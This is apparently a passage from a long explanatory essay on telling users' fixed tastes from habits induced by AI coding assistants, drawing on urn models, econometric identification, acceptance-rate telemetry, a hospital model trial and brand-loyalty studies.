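Two obvious tests would miss state dependence, the effect of past choices on later ones, in a long record from Pólya's urn, because each user's draws look exactly like draws at a constant rate. Heckman suggests comparing a person's rate at different stages of life; if it stays the same, there is no evidence of state dependence. The other test predicts each choice from the person's past choices, while allowing every person their own baseline. Without separate baselines, lasting differences between people would look like an effect of the past, but with the urn's record, the baselines would remove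 the real effect too.

The exact match between Pólya's urn and fixed tastes is easily broken, and Pemantle says that the urn's exchangeability "appears to be a stroke of luck". In Heckman's third urn, a red draw adds a red ball but a black draw adds nothing. If red stands for accepting a suggestion and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the probability of accepting and then rejecting is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while the probability of rejecting and then accepting is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Fixed tastes always make these two probabilities equal, so a record of choices can distinguish this kind of habit from fixed tastes. Real habits have no reason to follow Pólya's rule, and many of them can probably be distinguished in this way too. But a difference between the two orders only rules out constant tastes. Tastes that drift for outside reasons could also produce it, and so could an assistant that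 has improved.

### What more data can and cannot do

In econometric terms, taste and habit are not separately *identifiable* from a record of choices alone. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call two explanations *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probability to essentially every possible set of data. A quantity is identifiable only if all observationally equivalent explanations give it the same value.

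Recording more choices would not solve this problem. If a company with 50 users can't tell whether the true acceptance rate is 22% or 25%, more users would settle the question. But with Pólya's urn, more users only give a more accurate estimate of how common each sequence is, and both explanations predict the same frequencies. Longer histories don't help either, since the formula holds for every n. Someone who starts out thinking that habit and fixed taste are equally likely should still think so after reading the whole log.

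The probability that a user will accept the next suggestion is identifiable by the same definition. In both populations, a user who has accepted k of n suggestions will accept the next with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), so we can predict that choice without knowing which population the user belongs to. The explanations differ only in what they imply would have happened under different circumstances, such as whether the user would accept fewer early returns today if the first ones had been worse.

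The urn is a special case. *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment* (Torgovitsky, 2019) examines what can be learned from a log of yes-or-no outcomes without assuming any particular kind of habit or taste. Each person has two potential responses to the current suggestion, one if they had accepted the previous suggestion and one if they had rejected it. State dependence means that the two responses differ. We see only one of them, because each person either accepted or rejected the previous suggestion.

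In the earlier example, 34% of users accepted twice, 34% rejected twice, and 32% switched. A user is *steered* if they would repeat their last response either way, accepting after an acceptance and rejecting after a rejection. Users who switched can't be steered, but any of those who gave the same response twice might be, or they might have given the second response regardless. The share of steered users could therefore be anything from 0% to 68%. By similar reasoning, the share who would do the opposite of whatever they did last time is between 0% and 32%. Torgovitsky proves that the possible range for both groups together is always 0% to 100%. A log alone can never rule out that past choices affect nobody, or that they account for all of the persistence.

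Assumptions narrow the range. Torgovitsky, for example, uses stationarity, which here would mean that the mix of potential responses in the population stays the same over time. Any change in the overall acceptance rate would then have to come from state dependence, so the programmer's move from rejecting early returns to accepting them would be evidence of it, at least if many programmers did the same. But stationarity is hard to defend for a product like Cursor's Tab, where the company could deploy a new version of the model every couple of hours. People may accept more suggestions simply because the suggestions are better. Economists have used similar assumptions to estimate habit from purchase records, and their results depend on which assumptions they chose.

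### How random assignment breaks the tie

The alternative to assuming more is to change what users experience, and to let chance decide who gets which experience.

In both Pólya's urn and its twin population with fixed tastes, 75% of users who accepted their first two suggestions are expected to accept the third, since (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4. With fixed tastes, this is because users who accept twice tend to be people who like early returns, while in the urn it is because the two acceptances added two red balls.

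A coin flip could assign each new user to one of two groups. In one group, the first two suggestions are so plainly right that everybody accepts them. In the other, they are so plainly wrong that everybody rejects them. Both groups then get the same third suggestion, an ordinary early return.

| Population | Accept the third after two easy acceptances | Accept the third after two easy rejections |
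|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 50% | 50% |
| Pólya's urn | 75% | 25% |

The first two responses now contain no information about anyone's taste, because the coin decided them. If tastes are fixed, the groups have the same mix of people and accept the third suggestion equally often. If accepting one suggestion makes accepting the next more likely, their acceptance rates differ by 50 percentage points. That figure assumes that an easy acceptance builds the habit as much as any other. Lewbel uses the same coin flip to illustrate identification. When chance decides who gets a treatment, the difference between the groups' average outcomes is the treatment's average effect. The method also works if tastes drift for outside reasons, since they drift in both groups.

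However, the assigned experience has to push people in a known direction. Suppose the company gave half its users the assistant three months early, then compared everybody's responses to the next hundred suggestions. In Pólya's urn, those three months would push as many people up as down. Because the order of draws makes no difference, the early group's later responses would have exactly the same distribution as the late group's first responses, and the experiment would find no difference. This result depends on the urn being perfectly balanced. If seeing or accepting early returns encourages them more than rejecting them discourages them, the average will move. Still, the risk of missing an effect is a good reason to vary which style or quality of suggestion people see, as well as whether they see any.

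An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Torgovitsky points out that the average effect is the share of people whom the experience pushes one way minus the share it pushes the other way. If a month of early returns led 30% of programmers to adopt the style and another 30% to avoid it, the average effect would be zero, even though the assistant had changed most programmers' behaviour.

Random assignment can show that the earlier suggestions had an effect, but not whether they changed users' expectations, habits or tastes. Separating those still requires giving users bad suggestions or taking the assistant away for a while, and a company would have to decide how much of this it can reasonably do to people in the middle of their work.

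### When a user misreads the results

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a related problem with a more detailed model of the user. They ask when an observer, such as an AI system, can tell whether someone's choices reflect an accurate view of their options or a cognitive bias.

Their model is a *multi-armed bandit*. In each round the user picks one of several options, which then succeeds or fails. A programmer, for example, might choose between taking the suggested code and writing their own. Each option has a true success rate, which the user doesn't know and gradually learns. The user chooses by a rule called *Thompson sampling*. For each option, they imagine a success rate that is plausible given the results so far, then they pick the option with the highest imagined rate. As a result, the user mostly sticks with options that have worked but sometimes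 tries uncertain ones. The observer sees the user's picks but not the results.

A biased user follows the same rule but misreads some results. In the simplest version, which Biechy and colleagues call *static*, the user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v, whatever they believed beforehand. If an option really succeeds at rate μ, the user sees it succeed at rate

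```
ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)
```

For example, suppose an option works 60% of the time, and a user recognises 75% of successes but mistakes 15% of failures for successes. This user thinks the option worked 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 51% of the time. Now suppose an unbiased user is in a different environment, where the option really does work 51% of the time and the success rates of all the other options are adjusted in the same way. The first theorem is that these two users produce exactly the same distribution of choices, for any number of rounds.

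Both users start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probability of picking any given option. If they pick the same option, they have the same chance of seeing a success. Their beliefs after the first round therefore have the same distribution, and so do their second choices. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so no method that uses only the choices can tell the two users apart better than a coin toss.

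In one setting that Biechy and colleagues simulated, u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, so users are more likely to see a success when an option has failed than when it has succeeded. They come to favour the worst option, and their records look just like those of an unbiased user for whom that option is the best. The simulation results match the algebra. Across the main tests, with records of up to 800 choices, standard classifiers were right 50.0% of the time, plus or minus 0.3 points. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better when it read the records as text.

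The theorem depends on the observer not seeing the results. In the same simulations, an observer who saw which choices succeeded could gradually tell the two users apart. The maker of a coding assistant may see only some results, such as when accepted code fails a test or the user deletes it. That would help to spot a programmer who overlooks bugs, but it would help much less with a choice between early returns and nested conditions, which work equally well.

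### Forcing failures to expose a bias

The second kind of bias in the paper depends on what the user already believes. It is a version of confirmation bias: the user always recognises a success, but the more they expect an option to succeed, the less likely they are to register a failure. If m is the success rate they expect, the chance that they register a failure as a failure is at most

```
C(1 − m)^p,   with C > 0 and p > 1
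```

which shrinks quickly as m approaches 1. This can trap people. A user who has some early luck with a poor option becomes more confident, therefore notices fewer failures, and becomes more confident still. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has a positive probability of choosing a worse option forever, as long as they don't start out giving too much weight to the chance that one of the alternatives is nearly perfect. In one simulation, the biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by round 1,000, measured against always choosing the best option.

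An observer can test for this stubbornness by making the favoured option fail several times in a row and seeing whether the user gives it up. Suppose a user's belief amounts to five successes and one failure, so they expect the option to succeed 5/6 of the time, or 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's belief amounts to five successes in 22 tries, or 23%, and they will probably switch to something else. A biased user who saw all 16 failures as successes now expects a success rate of 21/22, or 95%, and stays. The second main theorem is that, if the bias is strong enough and the user is confident enough at the start, a finite run of failures separates the two types with an error as small as the observer chooses.

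With the settings used for this example, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 10% after 260 failures. In simulation, 16 were enough to reach the target separation. Biechy and colleagues also tried a gentler version, in which the observer lets the user choose freely and causes a failure whenever they pick the option. This took about 27 rounds but put unbiased users through fewer failures, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1, because they soon stopped picking the option. For weaker biases, the gentler test sometimes didn't reach the target within 600 rounds.

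The two theorems concern different biases, so together they do not show that watching can never reveal a biased user or that intervening always can. The proof that watching fails is for the static bias, and Biechy and colleagues say it is still unknown whether choices alone can reveal the belief-dependent kind. Forced failures are proven to work for the belief-dependent bias but may be useless for a static one. Suppose a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, so that v = 0. This user and the matching unbiased one both see a forced failure as a failure and lower their expectations by the same amount, so they remain indistinguishable. If v is above zero, the two users react differently to forced failures, but the paper has no result on how well that separates them and lists the choice of intervention as an open problem.

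### How far this fits a user taught by an assistant

The bandit model is closest to a learned expectation, since its user also chooses based on how well each option has worked so far. Confirmation bias has a counterpart too, since a programmer who trusts the assistant may blame a bug on their own prompt or never trace it back to the accepted line. The forced-failure test makes sense for telling a programmer who overlooks failures from one with an accurate expectation, because only the latter becomes more careful after several bad suggestions.

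The test has no category for reflex. Someone who presses Tab as soon as grey text appears isn't consulting a belief about success rates. They would keep accepting through a run of bad suggestions, and the test would label them as having confirmation bias because it has only two labels. Biechy and colleagues list habits and changing goals among the things their model leaves out, and say that their guarantees hold only if people are one of the types in the model. They also mention fatigue, annoyance and distrust, any of which could make an unbiased person behave oddly after 16 failures in a row. They consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use, and would prohibit fabricated outcomes.

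A company can compare many users of the same assistant, a possibility the main theorem leaves out. Biechy and colleagues suggest that if all users face the same environment, their pooled choices might reveal that environment, which could make most individual biases visible. But if environments can differ between users in any way, a biased population can again make the same choices as an unbiased one. Programmers who share an assistant work on different code under different team rules, so their situation is probably somewhere between these extremes.

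The model is least useful for telling a prior preference from an induced one. Its users are biased or unbiased from the start, and the system they interact with doesn't make them so. Success rates are also facts about the options, so a user can be wrong about them. But if months of suggestions have made early returns more pleasant for a programmer to read, the programmer isn't wrong about any such fact. That programmer would probably stop accepting early returns that broke the program as quickly as anyone else, so the test would class them as unbiased, just as it would a programmer who had always liked the style.

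## What records from systems in use show

Most published figures show people accepting more of an assistant's suggestions as they gain experience with it. None of these figures comes from an experiment, so a rise could have several causes. The model may have improved, or people may have started using it for different work. They may have become better at using it, or formed a habit of accepting its suggestions. The rate may also have risen only because people who disliked the assistant stopped using it.

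### Acceptance by length of use

*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reports GitHub's early figures for Copilot, in which users' acceptance rate rose over several months and showed no sign of levelling off after six. The paper attributes the rise to learning and predicts that productivity will keep growing as people get used to the tool. It also cites survey research in which developers' self-reported productivity closely tracked their acceptance rates. This is limited evidence that users prefer the suggestions they accept, since someone who accepts them out of habit may feel productive too.

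*Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a one-year study of a company's use of an assistant called DeputyDev, reports a much steeper rise. The assistant's coding tool came out in March 2025, and its acceptance rate rose from 4.7% to 38.0% over six months. The rate held at 35% to 38% while the volume of generated code grew enormously. These figures track the company, not individual users. Only about 4% of engineers were active in the first month, so many later users were probably missing from the earlier figures. Users also seem to have moved from a chat mode, where they copied code by hand, to an "act" mode. If the log now counts as accepted some code that users would once have copied, the rate can rise without anyone liking the code more.

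Acceptance rates did not rise at every company. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) describes an evaluation by Bakal and colleagues at ZoomInfo, where more than 400 developers used Copilot. The developers consistently accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines.

For agents, approving an action is the nearest equivalent to accepting a suggestion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and people with 750 or more did so in over 40%. The rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% at around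 ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

The interruptions might suggest that experienced users are still paying attention, but some of the increase probably comes from turning approval off. Users who do this can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step, so they have to interrupt it. Their automatically approved sessions also contain no decisions about individual steps. A company that counted each of those steps as an acceptance would mistake one change of settings for hundreds of judgements.

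### When dissatisfied users leave

Suppose 100 people start using an assistant. Fifty of them accept 20% of its suggestions and fifty accept 40%, so the average is 30%. Then 25 people from the first group give up on it. The average among the remaining 75 is

```
(25 × 20% + 50 × 40%) / 75 = 33.3%
```

The rate has gone up by more than three percentage points although nobody changed.

A company can check for this by calculating the first-month average for only the 75 who stayed. In this example, that average was already 33.3%, so the rise disappears.

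A company that follows the same people can still be misled if it pools all their suggestions. Suppose instead that all 100 people stay, and that each sees 100 suggestions in the first month. Later, the fifty who accept suggestions more often start using the assistant twice as much. They now accept 4,000 of 10,000 suggestions, while the other fifty accept 1,000 of 5,000. The pooled rate is again 33.3% (5,000 of 15,000). Averaging each person's own rate would correctly give 30% in both months.

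Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. When a session ran into trouble, people who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who abandon sessions also seem likelier to stop using the product, though one doesn't always lead to the other.

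This kind of selection could explain much of the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic published the figures in February 2026, five months after the earliest sign-ups in the sample, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day or more. Most users presumably don't. As an extreme case, suppose 20 of every 100 new users turn on automatic approval immediately and the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of automatically approved sessions rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. Automatic approval may even help people reach 750 sessions, because they don't have to watch each one. I would be surprised if selection explained the whole rise, but the published averages don't rule it out.

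Users leaving can't explain the rise in DeputyDev's acceptance rate from 4.7% to 38%. If each user's rate had stayed constant, nearly nine in ten users would have had to leave to produce that rise, even if those who left had never accepted anything. But adoption was growing. Users who joined later and liked the tool better could have contributed, as could the move away from chat.

### Better models and different work

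As users gain experience with an assistant, they usually also receive updates to it, and either can change how often they accept suggestions. Comparing new and long-standing users on the same day, when both have the same model, can help separate the two effects. Suppose people who joined in June accepted 25% of suggestions at first and 35% in December, while people who joined in December accepted 32% at first. If the groups are otherwise alike, three of the ten percentage points come from experience and seven come from the model or something else that changed for everybody. The groups may well differ, since early adopters are often enthusiasts.

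Updates don't always raise acceptance. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor. The company wouldn't disclose its model versions but confirmed that newer editors tended to have newer models. It attributed the lower acceptance to ongoing changes in the editor and its code libraries, because the model had learned from older code. Users of such an assistant could become more willing to accept suggestions while their acceptance rate fell.

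The acceptance rate can also rise because the software makes fewer suggestions, as it did with Cursor's Tab. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, tested a filter that used signals such as typing speed to decide whether to request a suggestion. Nine developers at a research centre used the assistant enough to be included in the results. Acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the filter blocked about 35% of requests.

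Blocking requests accounts for only part of the increase. Developers originally accepted 18.4 of every 100 suggestions. If the filter had removed 35 that they would have rejected, and nothing else had changed, they would have accepted 18.4 of the remaining 65, or 28.3%. Something else must have added the other six points. It could be chance, with so few people, a change in what they were working on, or growing experience, because most of them had never used an assistant inside their editor before. Al Awad and colleagues compared the periods before and after they introduced the filter, so they can't rule out any of these explanations.

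People's work with these tools changes quickly. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over seven months. Operating software grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. Users might be more willing to let an agent draw a chart unsupervised than to let it repair a program that customers depend on.

Still, the decline in debugging alone is too small to double the use of automatic approval. Even if nobody used it for debugging and everyone used it at a constant rate for everything else, that decline would raise the overall figure only from 20% to about 24% (20 × 81/67). An individual's work could change far more than this with experience, but we can't see that in the averages.

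### Skill or habit

Someone who has used an assistant for months may have learned to write a clear comment first, or to ask for one small piece at a time. The suggestions then improve even if the model hasn't changed, so the user is right to accept more of them.

Anthropic found some evidence that competent people hand over more work. It had Claude read each transcript and rate the user's expertise at the task. Each request led to about five agent actions in a typical novice session, compared with 12 in a typical expert session. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions. So letting an agent do more is not in itself a sign of inattention. However, the ratings concern knowledge of the subject, not practice with the tool. The sample also averages fewer than two sessions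 per person, so it is poorly suited to tracking how people learn.

Some evidence hints at habit instead. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a study by He and colleagues of developers who adopted Cursor. Their gains in development speed came mostly in the first two months and then disappeared, while warnings from code-checking software and the complexity of the code stayed higher. GitHub's users, by contrast, were accepting more and more suggestions after six months. If both patterns held for the same people, the later acceptances would not be making them noticeably faster, which is what one would expect if they were accepting suggestions out of habit. But the products and users differ, and the greater complexity of the code might have cancelled out a real gain in speed.

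### Why a good predictor may explain little

*Predicting Developer Acceptance* has the most detailed data on differences between people. Its logs cover about 66,000 suggestions on 12 projects over six months, and the researchers kept only differences that were statistically significant and reasonably large.

The project mattered as well as the developer's own recent record, and accepted suggestions tended to be in projects where acceptance was already common. They also tended to follow longer gaps between suggestions, perhaps because frequent interruptions break concentration. There was typically less existing code before the cursor when developers accepted a suggestion, and the researchers suggest that people starting something new are more open to help. Neither the length of the suggestion nor the time of day made a significant difference.

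A model using these features predicted acceptance correctly 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The paper interprets the importance of past acceptance as a sign of a feedback loop in which satisfaction leads to more use and more trust. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

Two developers might each accept 60% of suggestions in a week, one because the model handles their routine code well and the other because they press Tab at almost anything. The predictor correctly gives both a high chance of accepting the next suggestion, but their past rates don't show why they accepted. As with Pólya's urn, even perfect prediction can leave taste and habit indistinguishable. Telling the two developers apart would again require showing them some bad suggestions.

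Differences between projects have the same problem. A project's code may be repetitive, its style rules may happen to match the assistant's, or its programmers may have picked up one another's habits.

Two of the features that made no significant difference are more informative. One was the number of suggestions a developer had received in the past week, so heavy recent exposure alone was not associated with acceptance. The other was how often developers modified code they had accepted. If reflex explained the high acceptance rates, developers might be expected to modify more of that code afterwards. Both results are weak evidence against habit, because a week is short compared with months of use and the log recorded modifications only until the next suggestion was triggered.

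### The clinician who could predict the model

In an unusually well-described case at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, someone apparently absorbed a model's judgement without accepting suggestions from it. The hospital treats infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Most cases clear up, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. Clinicians monitor the infants with repeated ultrasounds and may also order a nuclear scan, which exposes the child to radiation and can require a needle and a catheter. Researchers at the hospital built a model that estimates the chance of an obstruction from the ultrasound images, hoping to spare some children the scan.

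In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe how they tested a model. In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about real patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see those predictions. From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded the model's predictions and later collected the decisions about surgery.

Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who led the hydronephrosis clinic, also oversaw the model. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she found over time that she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. The model was still in its silent phase then and had no official role in care. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

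Kwong's team described the case in *When the Model Trains You*, published in NEJM AI (full reference in Medical Xpress, 2024). They called the change *induced belief revision*. Clinicians can develop an unconscious intuition while collecting and labelling data for a model, or by repeatedly seeing the model's inputs and outputs. Hiding the prediction for today's patient does not prevent either if the clinician has already learned the pattern from other patients.

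The hospital calls Rickard's improvement a direct result of exposure to the model and says nothing else in her practice had changed. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one person. Three more years of reading ultrasounds might have made her more confident anyway, and the account doesn't compare her with a similar clinician who had never seen the model. Her ability to anticipate the model's output is better evidence that she learned from it than the fall in scans. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, describe the case as a change in "a group of clinicians" rather than in one, although they also cite laboratory evidence that people keep copying a model's errors after it is gone.

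This kind of learning can distort the data used to judge the model. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction, and clinicians decide whether to operate. Suppose the model flags 20 kidneys. If uninfluenced clinicians would operate on 12, the model appears to be right about 60% of them. If clinicians who have learned its criteria operate on 15 of the same 20, that figure rises to 75%, though the model hasn't improved.

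Nobody has shown how much of this happened at SickKids. The one large change in the model's measured performance was a fall from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the first silent trial, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers traced most of the fall to image files in a different format, and converting the files brought the score back to 0.85.

The fall in scans also changes the baseline for any later test. If open use of the model brought the scan rate down to, say, 55%, a trial starting from 58% would show a drop of three points. Measured from the original 80%, the drop would be 25 points, though some of that might have come from Rickard's growing experience.

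Rickard's team suggests limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care. Their follow-up trial is due to start in August 2026 with 322 children. As a further safeguard, a clinician will write down a plan before seeing the model's prediction and may then revise it, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2026). An expert who doesn't know whether the plan changed will make the final decision.

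The trial's main measure is how often clinicians revise their plans immediately after seeing the prediction. This should capture the model's immediate influence but could miss the kind Rickard noticed. A clinician who gradually absorbs the model's criteria will write first plans that already agree with it, and so will make fewer revisions. Similarly, a programmer who has learned to type early returns before the grey text appears will leave fewer acceptances in the log.

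## Statistical models that estimate habit from choice histories

A household that buys the same margarine every week may like that brand best, or it may buy the brand because it did so last time. A programmer who keeps accepting early returns poses much the same problem. Marketing researchers have worked on the problem for household purchases since the 1950s. Supermarkets keep changing their prices, which gives these researchers information that a plain log of choices lacks.

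### What a price cut reveals

Suppose 20% of households buy Shedd's, a margarine brand, in an ordinary week. During a one-week sale, 50% buy it, and then the price goes back up. If households have fixed tastes and no habits, 20% will buy Shedd's the week after the sale, because what they bought during the sale doesn't affect what they buy next.

Now suppose that each household has a 40% chance of buying Shedd's if it did so last time and a 15% chance if it didn't. These rates also give 20% in ordinary weeks. But in the week after the sale, the share is

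```
0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15% = 27.5%
```

The extra 7.5 percentage points come from habit. The sale changed what people had recently bought but not their tastes, at least if it didn't coincide with something like an advertising campaign.

*State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2009) applied this idea to the purchases of 429 households that bought tub margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice between 1993 and 1995. When households bought an orange juice that wasn't their usual favourite, it was on discount nearly 60% of the time. After buying Minute Maid at a discount, households chose it again on their next purchase 74% of the time, although it made up only 43% of purchases overall. This hints at habit, but people who buy Minute Maid on sale probably also like it more than people who never buy it.

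To separate the two, Dubé and colleagues used a model in which each household gives each brand a value:

```
value = liking for the brand − price sensitivity × price + loyalty bonus
```

The bonus applies only to the brand the household bought last. The household tends to pick the brand with the highest value, but its choice is partly random. Each household has its own likings, price sensitivity and bonus.

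A model that is too restrictive about how tastes vary between households will find habit where there is none. Suppose half of all households love Shedd's and half can't stand it. A researcher who assumes that liking follows a bell curve, with most households near the middle, can't explain why so many of them always or never buy Shedd's, and will attribute this to the loyalty bonus. Dubé and colleagues therefore built the distribution of tastes out of five overlapping bell curves. The resulting distribution for Shedd's had two peaks. The loyalty bonus still improved the fit, and using ten curves instead of five made no useful difference.

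As a further check, they shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips. If the bonus only reflected leftover differences in taste, it should improve the fit to the shuffled trips as much as to the real ones. For margarine, it didn't improve the fit to the shuffled trips at all. For orange juice, it kept about a quarter of its original advantage (25 of 94 points on a logarithmic scale), so it may have picked up some differences in taste there. The test would miss a habit that works like Pólya's urn, in which the order of choices carries no information.

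A household might also go through phases, such as a few weeks of wanting Shedd's for reasons unrelated to past purchases. Shuffling breaks up phases as well as habits, but discounts can help distinguish them. Someone who bought Shedd's only because it was cheap wasn't in a Shedd's phase and has no reason to stick with it apart from habit. Discounted purchases created about as much loyalty as full-price ones for orange juice, and only slightly less for margarine.

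### Search, learning and the size of the effect

People may also buy the same brand again because looking for another takes effort. Dubé and colleagues cite an observation that shoppers took 13 seconds on average from entering an aisle to making their choice. A display makes another brand easy to find, so it should weaken loyalty if search effort is the cause. Displays did increase sales of the brands they showed, but the loyalty bonus for the last brand bought was nearly the same with and without them. This test covers only orange juice, because margarine seldom had displays.

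People may also stick to a brand because they are unsure how good the others are. Loyalty should then fade with experience, but it didn't fade as a household's purchases of a brand added up, and there was no sign that it was weaker in households whose main shopper was over 35. However, most households probably knew these established brands before the record began, so they had little left to learn. An assistant is new to its users and its quality keeps changing, so what users have learned to expect from it could easily explain much of the persistence in its log.

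The median household behaved as if leaving its last margarine brand cost an extra 44 cents, or 28% of the average price. For orange juice, the figure was 56 cents, or 21%. For margarine, this implied cost was at least 75% of the price for the top quarter of households and 4% or less for the bottom tenth.

The nature of the bonus is less clear. Dubé and colleagues describe it as extra value that people get from a brand they recently bought or, equivalently, as a psychological cost of switching. Extra value would correspond to an induced preference, while a switching cost is closer to an acceptance habit. Both predict the same purchases, so the study can't distinguish them.

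### When the record starts too late

Purchase records rarely go back to a household's first margarine purchase. If a household buys Shedd's in the first recorded week and every week after that, it may always have liked Shedd's or may have formed the habit years earlier. Economists call this the *initial conditions problem*.

Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, examined two common shortcuts for setting a household's brand loyalty at the start of the record. Some researchers assume the household has none. The first purchase then looks like pure taste, which makes the estimate of habit too low. Others treat the first brand purchased as the one the household was already loyal to, but ignore that people tend to be loyal to brands they like. Later purchases of the same brand then look too much like habit, which makes the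 estimate too high.

The errors are large even with fairly long records. In simulations with 2,000 households and 30 shopping trips each, the true average loyalty bonus was 1. Assuming no initial loyalty gave an estimate of 0.76, and ignoring the link between loyalty and taste gave 3.04. With 100 purchases per household, the estimates were 0.96 and 1.06 respectively, but a household would take well over a decade to buy margarine 100 times.

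Simonov and colleagues propose a correction that calculates how likely a household with given tastes is to start with each possible loyalty, then averages over the possibilities. They applied all three methods to the margarine data from the earlier study. The last column below shows each estimate as an effect on the odds of buying the same brand again.

| Assumption about the start of the record | Average loyalty bonus | Odds multiplied by |
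|---|---|---|
| No loyalty to any brand | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| Loyalty to the first brand bought, unrelated to taste | 3.10 | 22 |
| Corrected for the link with taste | 1.14 | 3.1 |

Simonov and colleagues report that the bias can reach a factor of 2 to 2.5. In this table, the low estimate is too small by a factor of about 1.7, and the high one is too large by a factor of about 2.7. The team, which includes all three researchers who wrote the original study, concludes that it underestimated loyalty.

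As an easy check, they also suggest running both shortcuts to see whether the results agree. In most of their simulations the true value lay between the two results, but they have no proof that it always does, and it didn't when people tended to avoid the brand they had just bought.

The correction assumes that people's choices have settled into a long-run pattern. This is reasonable for purchases of a margarine that has been on sale for decades, but not for the choices of a programmer in their third month with an assistant that is still changing.

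An assistant's maker can often avoid this problem by using a log that runs from a user's first day. The user then has no earlier loyalty to that assistant, so the simplest shortcut is correct. The problem returns if the user previously had another assistant with a similar style, or if the company keeps only the last few months of records.

A log also reaches 100 choices much faster than a shopping record does. This helps if habit depends on the last choice, as in the margarine model, because the starting point soon stops mattering. But if a habit takes months to build, 100 suggestions may cover only a few days of that time.

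### Estimating habit with fewer assumptions

The estimated loyalty bonus depends on a specific formula, and a different formula might give a different estimate. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, avoid this dependence by extending Torgovitsky's method from yes-or-no outcomes to choices among several brands. They ask what share of people would buy a brand if they had bought it last time, but would buy something else if they had last bought a different brand. As in Torgovitsky's work, choices alone can never rule out a share of zero.

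Past prices can help rule out the explanation that people repeat purchases only because their preferences are stable. For example, two groups of shoppers might face the same prices today, though Shedd's margarine was cheap for the first group last week and expensive for the second. Today 55% of the first group and 40% of the second buy it. If last week's price affects today's choice only through what people bought last week, and the groups are otherwise alike, then both contain the same share of people who would buy Shedd's today regardless of their last purchase. The 15-point difference must come from people whose choice today depends on that purchase, so they make up at least 15% of shoppers. The true share could be much higher, because last week's price changed only some people's purchases.

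The assumption can fail. Someone who saw Shedd's at half price last week may refuse to pay full price today or wait for the next sale, regardless of what they bought that week.

Kong and colleagues studied purchase records from 2004 to 2007 for eight kinds of product, from coffee to yogurt. Besides using past prices, they assumed that the mix of potential choices at given prices stays stable over time, and that people who just bought a brand are at least as inclined towards it as people who didn't. Under these assumptions, habit drove at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices across the categories.

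The range for a single brand can also be wide. Among people who had just bought Ragu spaghetti sauce twice in a row, the estimated share whose choice depended on habit was between 18% and 59%. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to 8% to 93%. Kong and colleagues write in their abstract that loyalty accounts for over 90% of repeat purchases in some categories, but in their results that figure is only the upper end of a range.

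The ranges are still narrow enough to rule out some bad models. When Kong and colleagues fitted conventional models in which every shopper had the same tastes and loyalty, the estimates of habit were above the upper limit in all eight categories. Someone who fitted a single acceptance habit to all users of an assistant, without allowing for differences in taste, would probably overestimate habit too.

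### What could play the part of a price cut

To apply these methods to an assistant's log, researchers need events that change what users have recently accepted for reasons unrelated to their taste. Ideally the events are temporary, so that all users later face the same conditions again.

Delay is probably the closest equivalent to a product's price. When servers are busy, suggestions arrive after the programmer has typed more of the line, which presumably makes accepting them less attractive. The suggested code needn't change, just as margarine doesn't change when it goes on sale. If programmers who had a week of slow suggestions keep accepting fewer after the speed returns to normal, their recent experience has probably affected their choices. But servers may be slowest when particular kinds of people are working, so the comparison should be between similar people who work at similar hours.

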